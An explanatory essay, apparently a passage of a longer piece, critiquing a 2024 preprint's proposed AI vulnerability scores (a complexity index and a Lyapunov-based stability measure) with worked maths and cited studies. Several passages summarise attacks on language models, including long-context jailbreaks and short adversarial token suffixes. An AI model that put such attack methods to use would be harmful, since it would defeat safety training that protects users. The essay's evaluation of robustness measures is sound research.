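# Measuring AI vulnerability with complexity, stability and game-theoretic indices, and whether one number can mean anything

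## What it means to give an AI system a vulnerability score

An AI vulnerability score is a single number that measures how easily somebody could make an AI system fail. Some scores come from tests in which people attack the system and count how often they succeed. Others use mathematics to measure a property of the system itself, such as how complicated it is, how sharply its output reacts to small changes in its input, or how well it holds up in a game against an opponent. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, an Australian security specialist, proposed three mathematical scores in a 2024 preprint (a paper released before peer review) and suggested adding them into one overall security score.

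People want vulnerability scores to help them make practical decisions. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems wants to know which is safer to deploy. A developer wants to know whether a new version is harder to attack than the old one. A regulator wants a minimum score that a product must meet before it can be sold. *Security-First AI* (2025) recommends scores as a systematic way to rank potential weaknesses, so that a security team knows what to fix first. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems that combine several components, points out that the software industry has public catalogues of known flaws, while attacks on AI lack any comparable classification. It calls for a severity score based on how sensitive the target is and how capable an attacker has to be.

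The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against adversarial attack. According to an article from the University of Edinburgh, the evidence so far makes this standard impossibly high if "resilient" is taken literally. With a trustworthy number, a regulator could require a specific level of resilience instead.

### Attackers, inputs and indices

Suppose a bank uses a model to read the amounts on handwritten cheques. A customer adds a faint pen stroke to a 1, and the model reads it as a 7, though a clerk would still see a 1. The altered cheque is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong.

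How much this should worry the bank depends on who the attacker is. A *threat model* describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what limits his attempts. The forger wants a bigger payout, knows roughly how cheque readers work but has never seen this one's code, can change only the ink on his own cheque, and can fail perhaps twice before the bank closes his account. Tampering by an employee with access to the model's training data requires a different threat model, and the same reader may be hard for the forger to fool but trivial for the employee. *SoK* gives a similar contrast, in which a flaw that someone can exploit remotely threatens far more systems than one that requires physical access to the machine.

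An *index* is a rule that assigns one number to a whole system so that people can rank systems or hold them to a threshold. A credit score, for example, reduces a person's financial history to one number so that a lender can compare applicants or refuse everyone below a cut-off.

That definition is demanding because it covers the "whole system". The severity score that *SoK* calls for would rate one attack at a time, which is easier because one can say what a given attack requires and what it would damage. An index has to cover every weakness at once, including those that nobody has found yet. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND examined generative AI systems piece by piece, from the training data and the step that cuts text into units, through the layers of the model, to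 the interfaces that people use. They identified 31 distinct classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally unlike traditional software flaws. If a single number for "security" leaves out any of these classes, its users need to know which.

### Describing, ranking and predicting

People who publish an index may be claiming quite different things with it, and the claims need different evidence.

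People who give an AI system a vulnerability score may only want to describe a property of it. "The output of this cheque reader never changes by more than 40 units for each unit of change in the input" is a statement about a mathematical function, and it is true or false regardless of what attackers do. Such a statement needs an exact definition and a computation that other people can repeat with the same result. If the quantity can only be estimated, the statement also needs some account of how far off the estimate may be.

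Ranking systems by a vulnerability index requires evidence that attackers under a stated threat model find the worse-scoring system easier to fool, and that this holds across many pairs of systems. The order also shouldn't depend on choices unrelated to security, such as the units of the input. Even simple measures can mislead. *Security-First AI* recommends, among other things, measuring the percentage drop in accuracy under attack. Suppose (the figures are invented) that cheque reader A falls from 98% to 90% and cheque reader B from 92% to 88%. B ranks as more resilient because its drop is smaller, but A still reads more cheques correctly under attack, and a bank would probably prefer A.

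Using a score to predict failures requires the most evidence. To show that a high score means more failures next year, someone has to record the scores first and count the failures afterwards, on systems that played no part in designing the index. The index should also predict better than simple guesses, such as "the system with the most users will attract the most attacks". Credit scores can meet this standard because lenders have records of enormous numbers of loans. AI security has no comparable records. MINT Lab's *AI Security Likelihood Analysis*, a project that plans an open database of AI incidents, notes that much research covers how severe incidents are and very little covers how likely they are.

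A vulnerability score is hard to validate when few systems are attacked. For example, an index might flag 20 of 100 deployed systems as high-risk, and two of the three systems that suffer a serious attack within the year might be among those 20. That would be weak evidence that the index works, because a random choice of 20 systems would include at least two of the three about one time in ten.

### Scales and validity

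What one can do with a score also depends on its scale. On an *ordinal* scale, such as "low, medium, high", only the order means anything, even if the words are replaced with 1, 2 and 3. That is enough for ranking, but averaging needs an *interval* scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences, as with degrees Celsius. For example, if system A has two components rated medium (2 and 2) and system B has one rated low and one rated high (1 and 3), both average 2. If "high" is instead written as 10, the order stays the same, but B's average rises to 5.5 and B looks much worse than A, although neither system has changed. A *ratio* scale adds a true zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Recovery time after an attack, another of the measures in *Security-First AI*, is on a ratio scale, since four hours is twice as long as two.

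A regulator who sets a fixed cut-off needs only an ordinal scale, provided that a given score means the same thing for every system and in every year. A regulator who demands a fixed improvement over the previous version needs an interval scale, and one who demands half the vulnerability needs a ratio scale. To choose where to put the cut-off, the regulator also has to know roughly how much harm goes with each score, which again requires predictive evidence.

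A number can be repeatable and have a good scale but still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is named after. In a primary school, shoe size goes up with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. A "Reading Index" based on shoe size would rank children roughly correctly across the whole school but poorly within a single class.

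An index of AI vulnerability might really track model size, and seem valid until someone compares two models of equal size. To establish construct validity, researchers would check that the index agrees with independent evidence of vulnerability, adds something to simpler measures, and changes when engineers deliberately make a system stronger or weaker.

### The 2024 preprint

The *Journal of Information Warfare*'s author page lists Ben Kereopa-Yorke as a senior information security specialist and AI security researcher at Telstra, the Australian telecommunications company, and as a master's student at UNSW Canberra. He is also on the core team of the Machine Learning Security Top Ten, a project of the software-security organisation OWASP. According to the page, his research includes quantifying risk in AI systems with chaos, dynamical systems and game theory, which is broadly what the preprint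 attempts.

He objects that each existing method captures only part of a system's vulnerability. Robustness methods measure the smallest change to an input that will fool a model, so they deal with particular kinds of attack. Parameter counts and similar measures of complexity depend on a particular architecture or set of assumptions. Testing and verification tools find individual errors. He proposes three measures to provide the overall view of a system's "intrinsic" vulnerabilities that he finds missing.

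The System Complexity Index (SCI) measures the length of a system's shortest complete description relative to the size of its input space. The rationale is that a more complicated system gives defenders more to check and attackers more to target. The Lyapunov Exponent for AI Stability (LEAIS) measures how strongly a small change in the input can change the output. It is named after the Lyapunov exponents of chaos theory, which measure how fast nearby paths drift apart. Nash Equilibrium Robustness (NER) treats the system and its adversaries as players in a game. At an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, and NER is the smallest departure that breaks the equilibrium. Kereopa-Yorke suggests either combining the three in a weighted sum or plotting each system as a point in three-dimensional space.

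He foresees developers using the measures to compare architectures, find weak spots early and check whether a defence has helped. Operators would compute them continuously on live systems and respond to threats in real time. Regulators would set thresholds for acceptable complexity, stability and robustness as a minimum standard for every system. He mentions autonomous vehicles, medical diagnosis and financial trading as possible applications.

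These uses rest on different claims. Comparing architectures requires a valid ranking. Live monitoring requires a number that changes when an attack begins, but a system's complexity doesn't change unless the attacker alters the system. *Security-First AI* recommends measuring departures from a baseline of normal operation, which an attack might cause. Legal thresholds are the hardest use to justify. A company could lose its market over one, and the public would rely on it, so a regulator would need evidence that systems on the wrong side of the line fail more often or more badly.

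The preprint contains no such evidence. In the abstract, Kereopa-Yorke promises to demonstrate the framework's advantages through comparative analysis, but the analysis is entirely verbal. He explains what SCI, LEAIS and NER would add to adversarial robustness measures, measures of complexity and interpretability, verification and testing techniques, and broader AI safety frameworks, but doesn't measure any system. For example, he argues that LEAIS can detect instabilities that the usual robustness measures may miss, but he doesn't present a model on which the two disagree.

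He also argues that the measures inherit their validity from the established theories behind them. This seems to be the weakest step in the preprint. The mathematics of shortest descriptions, chaos and equilibria is sound, but that doesn't show that the measures capture the vulnerability of an AI system. That is a question of construct validity, and only evidence about AI systems can answer it.

Kereopa-Yorke concedes much of this. He says that the measures may require a lot of computation for large systems, that they may not match actual security risks because of data quality, modelling assumptions and the constraints of particular domains, and that the framework needs more empirical studies. These admissions are hard to reconcile with his suggestion, earlier in the paper, that the framework can offer regulators a scientific and evidence-based approach.

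The empirical studies don't seem to have followed. As of October 2026, no revised version of the preprint has come to light, nor has any published attempt to compute SCI, LEAIS or NER for a real system. On the Australian Cyber Conference's speaker page from early 2025, *Ben Kereopa-Yorke*, he still described himself as exploring chaos and game theory as ways to quantify AI risk. A later profile on Sessionize, *Ben Kereopa-Yorke*, lists him as a senior security researcher at Microsoft. Speakers supply their own details on that site, and his subjects include red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and agentic systems, but the profile doesn't mention chaos or game theory. The three measures appear to be no better tested than they were in 2024, though that isn't evidence against them.

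Researchers still borrow indicators from other sciences, however. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. It too presents its indicators as an illustration of a method, and it discusses the method's limits.

### Why not just attack the system and count?

The case for an index of this sort is that it would measure a property of the system itself, which doesn't depend on the testers' imagination. An attack test covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. If they fool the cheque reader, the bank knows it can be fooled, but if they fail, the bank knows only that these testers couldn't do it with the methods and time they had. A forger with a new trick may still succeed.

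Engineers calculate how much a bridge can carry from its materials and shape before it is built, rather than loading it until it falls. AI has guarantees of this kind for narrow cases. If one can prove a limit on how fast a model's output changes as its input changes, then for any input where the right answer has a clear lead, no alteration below a certain size can flip the result, whatever method the attacker uses. An index that did something similar for a whole system would be very useful, particularly with 31 classes of vulnerability to test for and new models arriving all the time.

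A further argument comes from *agentic* systems, which act on their own over many steps. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a 2026 paper, treats robustness as something that emerges from an agent's interaction with its environment over time, rather than as a fixed property of a model. On this view, researchers should use control theory to study failures as deviations in the system's dynamics, not as isolated wrong answers. The paper is largely conceptual, and it describes its analysis that way where data are thin. Still, it gives a reason to look at stability and feedback, the concepts from which LEAIS takes its name.

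The argument is also a problem for any index computed from the model alone. Suppose a company runs an agent that can write only to a test folder, and then gives the same agent access to the payroll. The model is identical in both cases, so such an index would assign both the same score, but nobody would call the two deployments equally safe.

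## Complexity as a measure of vulnerability

The System Complexity Index (SCI) has this problem too, because it depends only on the system itself. It builds on the intuition that a car has more ways to break down than a bicycle. Turning that intuition into a number requires an exact definition of a system's "shortest complete description".

### The shortest description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, or K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs the object. A million zeros have a very low K, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the list itself can output them. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. An AI model is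 mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a file, so it has a K too.

No program can compute K for every object. Suppose somebody wrote one, and it was 10,000 bits long. They could add a few lines that go through all possible strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first string whose K is above a million. The whole program might be 11,000 bits long, but it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

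Compression gives an upper limit on K, since a compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs the original. But no general method can determine how far below that limit K lies. For example, an ordinary compressor detects no pattern in the first billion digits of pi, though a short program can generate them all.

K also depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages, the two values of K differ by at most a constant c, whatever the object. One can convert a program from either language to the other by putting an interpreter in front of it, so c is roughly the length of the longer interpreter.

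An interpreter of a few million bits hardly matters for a model of 100 billion bits, but it can be longer than a small control program, so the ranking of two such programs may depend on the language. The theorem also sets no upper limit on c. A company could design a language in which a one-letter program prints the company's model, and the model would have almost no complexity in that language. A safety standard that used K would therefore have to fix the language in advance.

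### From K to SCI

In *Quantifying AI Vulnerabilities* (2024), Kereopa-Yorke defines the index as

SCI(A) = K(A) / log(n)

where A is the system and n is the number of different inputs it can receive. If the logarithm is in base 2, log(n) is the number of bits it takes to pick out one input, so SCI is the number of bits of system per bit of input. Dividing by log(n) is meant to make systems with inputs of different sizes comparable. Because nobody can compute K, he suggests using the size of the compressed file instead. He names Lempel-Ziv compression, which replaces repeated passages with pointers to an earlier copy.

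The definition leaves open what counts as the system. Kereopa-Yorke includes the architecture, the parameters (the weights) and the training data, but the training data would account for nearly all of the complexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Qwen2.5 language models were trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At about 17 bits each, those tokens take up over a thousand times as many bits as the weights of the 14-billion-parameter version. The weights would add almost nothing to K, since a short training program could in principle regenerate them from the data. Two models of very different sizes trained on the same text would therefore have nearly the same SCI. Qwen2.5's developers also haven't released the training data, so no outsider could compute the score.

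Counting only the weights is more practical. A language model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits of weights. If it can read 8,192 tokens at a time (its *context*) from a vocabulary of 128,256, specifying one token takes just under 17 bits, and specifying a full input takes about 139,000 bits. Dividing the bits in the weights by the bits in the input gives an SCI of about 920,000 before compression.

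These are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) compressed that model from 16.06 to 11.26 gigabytes, 70% of its original size, without losing any information. This lowers its SCI to about 646,000. The table shows how two ordinary engineering changes affect the score.

| Version of the model | Size in bits | log₂(n) | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|
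| 16-bit weights, 8,192-token context | 1.28 × 10¹¹ | 139,000 | 920,000 |
| The same, after compression | 0.90 × 10¹¹ | 139,000 | 646,000 |
| 16-bit weights, 131,072-token context | 1.28 × 10¹¹ | 2,224,000 | 58,000 |
| 8-bit weights, 8,192-token context | 0.64 × 10¹¹ | 139,000 | 460,000 |

A context sixteen times as long cuts SCI to a sixteenth. Meta made this change between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 8-billion-parameter versions of the two compress to almost exactly the same size. By SCI, the newer model is far simpler and therefore safer, but it gives an attacker sixteen times as much room. Howe and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers *jailbroke* leading models (got them past their safety training) by filling a long context with examples of bad behaviour. The attack worked more often as the context grew longer. Howe and colleagues add that it is unclear whether long-context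 models are more susceptible or the attack simply benefits from more examples. Neither explanation fits the sixteenfold improvement in safety that SCI implies.

Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly halves SCI but changes the model itself much less. The ratio between the two SCI values changes somewhat with compression because, as *To Compress or Not?* (2025) found, 8-bit weights also contain some redundancy. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate benchmark study in which a small reasoning model's average score fell from 48.8% to 44.3% after conversion to 8 bits, and they note that the loss is hard to detect on many standard benchmarks. These results don't show which version is easier to attack, which would have to be tested by attacking both.

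### Other meanings of complexity

Several other quantities go by the name of complexity, and evidence about one of them doesn't automatically apply to the others.

*Parameter count* is the number of weights in a model. Unlike description length, it does not depend on their values. The *VC dimension* measures the range of what an architecture could learn. It is the largest number of points that models of that type can sort into two groups in every possible way. For example, straight lines can do this for three suitably placed points on a page but not for any four, so their VC dimension is three. Retraining a model to resist attacks changes its weights but not its parameter count or VC dimension.

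*Code complexity* describes the source code that people write. One common measure counts the independent paths through a function, and every "if" or loop adds to the count. A language model has billions of weights but relatively little code, so its description length can be enormous even when its code is quite simple.

A system's *attack surface* is the set of places where an attacker can send something in or get something out. If a bank lets its cheque reader accept photographs from customers' phones as well as scans from its branches, the attack surface grows a great deal, even if the bank adds only a page of code.

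Kereopa-Yorke closely links description length to attack surface, writing that SCI measures how much information an attacker would need to know or manipulate to compromise the system. This seems wrong, because attackers usually need very little. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, attacks on models of up to 14 billion parameters added 10 or 25 tokens to the end of a text, a few hundred bits at most. If attackers had to know or manipulate the whole description, a high SCI would make a system harder to compromise, which is the opposite of what the index is meant to indicate.

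### Whether long descriptions are hard to analyse

The argument for SCI has three premises: complex systems are harder to analyse, systems that are harder to analyse contain more undetected flaws, and description length measures the relevant kind of complexity.

The first premise is plausible for most meanings of "complex". Kereopa-Yorke notes that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system behaves as specified, often doesn't work on large models. Ratsaby (2024) provides perhaps the best theoretical support in *On system complexity, stability and performance*. He studies a family of simple systems that predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and proves that as their complexity rises, their stability falls and the guarantee on their performance becomes more sensitive to changes in the input.

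Ratsaby defines complexity as the number of bits needed to describe a system's output, per bit of input. The output he uses is a record of when the system predicts wrongly, so he measures the complexity of its behaviour. The size of the system's file doesn't determine how complex that behaviour is.

Something with a long description can also be easier to analyze than something with a short one. A price list for a million products has a long description that nobody can shorten much, but a clerk can check it line by line. The rules of SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, fit on a few pages, but nobody has published a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output.

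### Whether complicated systems hide more flaws

Software engineers have tested the second premise on ordinary code. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) studied the Firefox web browser and the Linux kernel in Red Hat's operating system. They tried to predict which source files contained known vulnerabilities, using measures of how complex the code was, how much it had changed, and how developers had worked on it. Models that used all three kinds of measure found over 80% of the vulnerable files and raised false alarms on fewer than 25% of the others.

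A model that finds most vulnerable files is useful, but most of the files it flags may still be harmless, because few files are vulnerable. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 files out of 1,000 contain a flaw. A model that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged a quarter of the other files would flag 24 vulnerable files and about 240 harmless ones, so only about one flagged file in eleven would have a flaw.

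Compared with choosing files at random, models that combined complexity with other measures cut the number of files to inspect by over 71%, but the number of lines of code by only about 28%. The flagged files must have been much longer than average, so some of the models' predictive power probably came from file length. Complexity also did worse on its own. *Is Complexity Really the Enemy of Software Security?* (Shin and Williams, 2008) compared nine measures of code complexity with security problems in Mozilla's JavaScript engine and found a correlation of 0.30 at best.

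These studies support a modest version of the second premise for code that people write, but it is less clear that they apply to a model's weights. A flaw in ordinary software is usually a mistake in particular lines, which an engineer can find and correct, while the weakness behind an adversarial example has no such location. Alhajjar and colleagues found that most classes of AI vulnerability are fundamentally unlike traditional software flaws.

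For models, the nearest test compares larger and smaller versions of the same design. Howe and colleagues attacked language models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The models did tasks such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review was positive. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it turned a right answer into a wrong one, so that models didn't look vulnerable merely because they were bad at the task.

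Attacks didn't consistently succeed more often on larger models, as they should have if long descriptions made models vulnerable. On film reviews, larger Pythia models were harder to fool. The strongest attack fooled the smallest almost every time but the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. Howe and colleagues concluded that larger models aren't consistently more robust unless they have had explicit safety training. When they tested whether Qwen2.5 models with such training would refuse harmful requests, robustness rose steadily with size.

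*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that the benefits of scale depend on the attack. It compares Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under two methods of attack, measuring how much computing power it takes to break each model rather than just how often attacks succeed.

These models are small by 2026 standards, and much larger ones could show a different pattern. But mixed results don't support using SCI, which always counts a longer description as a greater risk. In these experiments, when size made a difference, it more often helped.

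Training affected vulnerability far more than size did. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked their models and trained them on the successful attacks, a method called *adversarial training*. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. The training didn't change the number of weights or their format, so SCI before compression would be the same.

### What compression measures

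The third premise is the weakest. Kereopa-Yorke presents SCI as more fundamental than a parameter count because it depends on the information in a system, not just its size. Experiments on compression suggest that in practice the two are almost the same.

Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) tested standard compressors on AI models in *ZipNN*. Compressors that rely only on the Lempel-Ziv method saved no space on most models, because they work by finding repeated sequences, which are rare in model weights. Anyone who followed Kereopa-Yorke's suggestion literally would therefore usually get the original file size, which is the parameter count multiplied by the number of bits per weight.

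Other methods save space by giving short codes to common values. A typical 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its rough magnitude (the *exponent*) and seven for its exact digits. The sign and digits look almost random, but the exponents are predictable because most weights in a model have similar magnitudes. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the eight exponent bits in several leading models contain only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information.

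Zhang and colleagues compressed 15 language models with 7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and each shrank to between 68% and 72% of its original size. Ranking these models by compressed size would therefore order them almost entirely by parameter count.

The small differences in compression depend partly on the number format. *Huff-LLM* (2025) reports that some model families compressed noticeably less than others in one 16-bit format, but the difference disappeared in another.

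Compression also does not capture what makes a model work. Hershcovitch and colleagues randomly shuffled a model's weights and compressed the exponents again, and the result differed by no more than 0.05%. A language model with shuffled weights would produce gibberish but have almost the same estimated SCI as the original.

An untrained model shows how far the estimate can be from the true value. Its weights are normally random numbers that a short program can generate from a single starting number, so its true K is tiny, and with the dimensions in the example above its SCI would be below 1. But *LCT* (2026) calculates that random numbers drawn from a bell curve have about 2.55 bits of information in the exponent, against 2.58 to 2.70 in the main groups of weights of a trained model with 8 billion parameters. So the compressor would put the untrained model's SCI at about 600,000, close to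 the figure for a trained one.

Estimated complexity can rise when a model becomes safer. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that some popular models compress unusually well because their developers rounded the weights after training. One 32-bit model shrank to 42% of its original size, compared with about 83% for a typical 32-bit model. Further training soon removes this extra compressibility. Adversarial training, as a form of further training, could therefore roughly double such a model's SCI while making it much harder to fool.

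### Lessons from tests of generalisation

Researchers have already looked for a similar number to predict *generalisation*, which is how well a model handles new examples compared with those it learned from. Generalisation is easier to study than vulnerability because anyone can measure it by testing the model on new data. Many theorists expected complex models to generalise worse, much as Kereopa-Yorke expects them to be less secure.

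Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested over 40 measures of complexity on more than 10,000 image-recognition networks. They varied seven features, including depth, width and learning rate (how far the weights move at each step of training), and trained every network until it fitted its training data equally well. For each pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger gap between its performance on training data and on new examples. A measure scores 1 if it puts every pair in the right order, 0 if it does as well as guessing, and –1 if it puts every pair in the wrong order.

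Parameter count scored –0.18 and a measure based on VC dimension scored –0.25. Networks with more parameters tended to generalise slightly better, contrary to the theory. The most successful measures described how much perturbing a network's weights increases its errors. One of them scored 0.48, meaning it ordered about three in four pairs of networks correctly.

Jiang and colleagues also realised that a measure could score well just by tracking one feature of a network. They calculated that a measure that depended only on a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in one feature at a time and averaged the results over the seven features, which lowered the depth measure's score to 0.11.

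Averages can still hide failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should hold in every setting it is meant to cover. They tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each by its worst result. By this standard, none did better than chance, and for every measure there was some change to the networks after which its predictions were always wrong. The worst case also matters for a security index, because a developer who wants to pass a threshold will look for a change that improves the score without improving the system.

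Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that small changes in training can still greatly alter many measures while barely affecting performance. The path norm had done fairly well in the 2019 study, but when they switched from one standard training algorithm to another, its value fell from roughly 100,000 to roughly 0.1, while the network's error rate hardly changed. They report that the tightest existing mathematical guarantee on generalisation, which depends on how far one can compress a network, also fails their tests.

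None of these studies measured security, so they can't refute SCI directly. But they show how researchers could test it. Researchers would take many systems, change one feature at a time, attack every version in the same way, and check whether SCI ranks the results correctly, including in the worst case. The record of simpler measures on an easier problem gives little reason to expect SCI to pass this test.

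### Where complexity can still help

Kereopa-Yorke also suggests a more modest use for SCI: deciding which systems need the most testing. The evidence supports a similar use of other measures, but not of SCI, and only for comparing similar things. A security team with thousands of files of ordinary code around a model, such as the programs that read documents or pass commands to other software, can reasonably start with the longest and most complicated files. The team should check that it finds more flaws per hour when it sorts files by a complexity score than when it sorts them by length.

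Within one family of models, size can help a team decide how much computing power to use for testing. Howe and colleagues found that larger models always took more computing power to attack, because each attempt means running the model. If testers use the same amount on a small model and a large one, they make far fewer attempts on the large one, and it may look safer only because they tested it less. They should therefore use more on the larger model.

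## Lyapunov exponents as a measure of stability

Kereopa-Yorke's second measure, the Lyapunov Exponent for AI Stability (LEAIS), is based on how a system behaves rather than how long its description is. The intuition is again reasonable. A forger has an easier job if a faint pen stroke can swing a cheque reader's output from one extreme to the other. A Lyapunov exponent has an exact meaning in chaos theory, but some of that meaning is lost when the system is a neural network.

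### The exponent over infinite time

A *dynamical system* consists of a state and a rule that turns the current state into the next one. For example, the rule

x → 4x(1 − x)

turns any number between 0 and 1 into another. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.36, then 0.92, then 0.29, and it never settles down. If somebody starts from 0.1000001 instead, the two sequences agree closely at first. But the gap between them doubles at each step on average, and after about 23 steps the sequences have nothing to do with each other.

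The *Lyapunov exponent* measures this growth. At each step, the rule multiplies a tiny gap by the size of its slope at the current point, which here is |4 − 8x|. The exponent is the average of the natural logarithms of these factors over infinitely many steps. For this rule it is ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive exponent means neighbouring sequences separate exponentially, and a negative one means they converge.

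Over a few steps, the average depends heavily on the starting point. One step from 0.1 multiplies the gap by 3.2, which gives an average of 1.16, while one step from 0.45 multiplies it by 0.4, which gives –0.92. After three steps the averages are 0.83 and 0.58, and they both approach 0.69 only in the long run.

The *multiplicative ergodic theorem*, which Valery Oseledets published in 1968, gives conditions under which the average approaches a long-run value. In its basic form, the same rule must apply at every step, the system must have a stable long-run pattern of visits to its states, and the slopes must not be too extreme. The average then settles down for almost every starting point. If the pattern doesn't split into separate parts, it settles to the same number for almost all of them. One exception is a sequence that starts at exactly 0. It stays there, where the slope is 4, so its exponent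 is 1.39.

Because of this theorem, an exponent can describe a system and not just a starting point, as an index must. But the theorem doesn't give the average after 10 or 100 steps.

### Layers as time steps

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treat each layer as one step of time. For a network with L layers, the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* at an input x is

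λ(x) = (1/L) ln σ₁(J(x))

The *Jacobian*, J(x), is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input at x. Its *largest singular value*, σ₁, is the greatest factor by which the network can stretch a tiny change to x. If a network has 16 layers and σ₁ is 100, its exponent is ln 100 divided by 16, or about 0.29.

The theorem doesn't apply to such a network, because the network stops after L steps and each layer follows a different rule. The exponent therefore generally varies from input to input. It also depends on how one counts the steps. Suppose an engineer takes a 16-layer network and adds 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged. The network computes the same function, but its exponent halves.

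### Exponents and Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast neighbouring runs of a system separate, while a *Lyapunov function* is used to prove where a run will end up. The function gives each state a number that is zero at the safe state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. A system with such a function returns to the safe state, much as a ball that only rolls downhill reaches the bottom of a bowl.

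Suppose a drone should fly level, but any uncorrected tilt grows by 20% at each step. A controller made of a single artificial neuron reduces a tilt of x degrees by tanh(x) degrees, so the next tilt is 1.2x − tanh(x). The correction is close to x for small tilts but never more than one degree. The square of the tilt is a candidate Lyapunov function. It falls at every step as long as the 20% growth is smaller than the correction, which is true for any tilt up to just under 5 degrees. The drone therefore provably levels out from any such tilt. A tilt of 6 degrees grows to 6.2 and keeps growing, because the correction is smaller than the growth.

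The proof can also allow for an attacker. If the attacker can push the drone by up to 0.2 degrees at each step, a similar calculation shows that it still recovers from tilts of up to about 4 degrees, but only to within about 0.26 degrees of level. Checking the proof for a controller with thousands of neurons requires specialised software. The claim still specifies the safe state, the starting states and the disturbances, and it still assumes that the equations describe the real drone.

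An exponent can't support a claim like this. If the controller updates the drone's tilt in degrees by the rule x → 0.5x + 3, the gap between any two runs halves at each step, so the exponent is –0.69 and the system looks very stable. But every run ends at a tilt of 6 degrees, and if the drone crashes at that angle, it will crash every time.

### The LEAIS formula

Kereopa-Yorke defines his measure as

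LEAIS(A) = maxᵢ (1/t) log ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

where f(x) is the system's output for the input x, xᵢ is one coordinate of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, and t is the number of time steps. To compute it, one picks a random point in the input space and measures how steeply the output changes as each coordinate changes on its own. One then takes the logarithm of the steepest slope and divides by t. If the slopes are hard to calculate, he suggests nudging each coordinate slightly and measuring how far the output moves. He interprets a higher value as a sign that the system is less stable and more exposed to adversarial attack.

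The formula doesn't specify which output to use. A classifier usually computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. Multiplying all the logits by 10 keeps their order the same, so the cheque reader's answer for each cheque doesn't change, and any forgery that fools one version fools the other. But every slope becomes ten times as steep, so LEAIS rises by (ln 10)/t, or about 2.3/t.

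Using probabilities as the output makes the problem worse. Suppose the reader is choosing between two answers and favours one by 2 logits, a probability of 88%. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the lead to 20 and the probability to almost exactly 100%. The probability curve is nearly flat there, so the probability's slope with respect to the input is about five million times smaller than before, and LEAIS falls by about 15/t. This is an example of *vanishing gradients*, which can also misdirect attacks that follow the slope. The same harmless change therefore makes the system look less stable when LEAIS is measured on logits and far more stable when it is measured on probabilities.

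One could also take the final answer as the output. It stays constant until the input crosses a boundary between two answers, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every classifier would get the same perfect score.

### What LEAIS gets wrong

LEAIS considers one input coordinate at a time, but a forger can alter many pixels at once. Consider a system that adds up the brightness of 10,000 pixels:

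f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀

The slope along each coordinate is 1, so LEAIS is zero. But the gradient, which combines all the slopes, has a length of 100, and an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 moves the output by 100. A second system doubles the first pixel and ignores the rest. The same attacker can move its output by only 0.02, but LEAIS ranks it as less stable because its steepest slope is 2. The finite-time exponent avoids this error because it uses the largest singular value, which accounts for every direction.

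LEAIS also depends on the units of the input. Recording brightness on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes every slope 255 times smaller and lowers LEAIS by 5.5/t, although the images and the answers are the same.

A cheque reader that answers "7" to everything has a slope of zero, so its LEAIS is minus infinity, which indicates the greatest possible stability. This may be the easiest of the problems to fix, since an accuracy check would rule out such a reader. But it shows that LEAIS alone can't measure whether a system works under attack.

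The exponent also depends on t, the number of time steps. A classifier that reads a cheque once has no time steps, and Kereopa-Yorke's definition doesn't say what to use instead. Setting t to 1 and setting it to the number of layers can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose network A has 50 layers and a steepest slope of 100, while network B has 10 layers and a steepest slope of 10. With t = 1, A scores 4.6 and B scores 2.3, so B looks more stable. With t equal to the number of layers, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.23, so A looks more stable.

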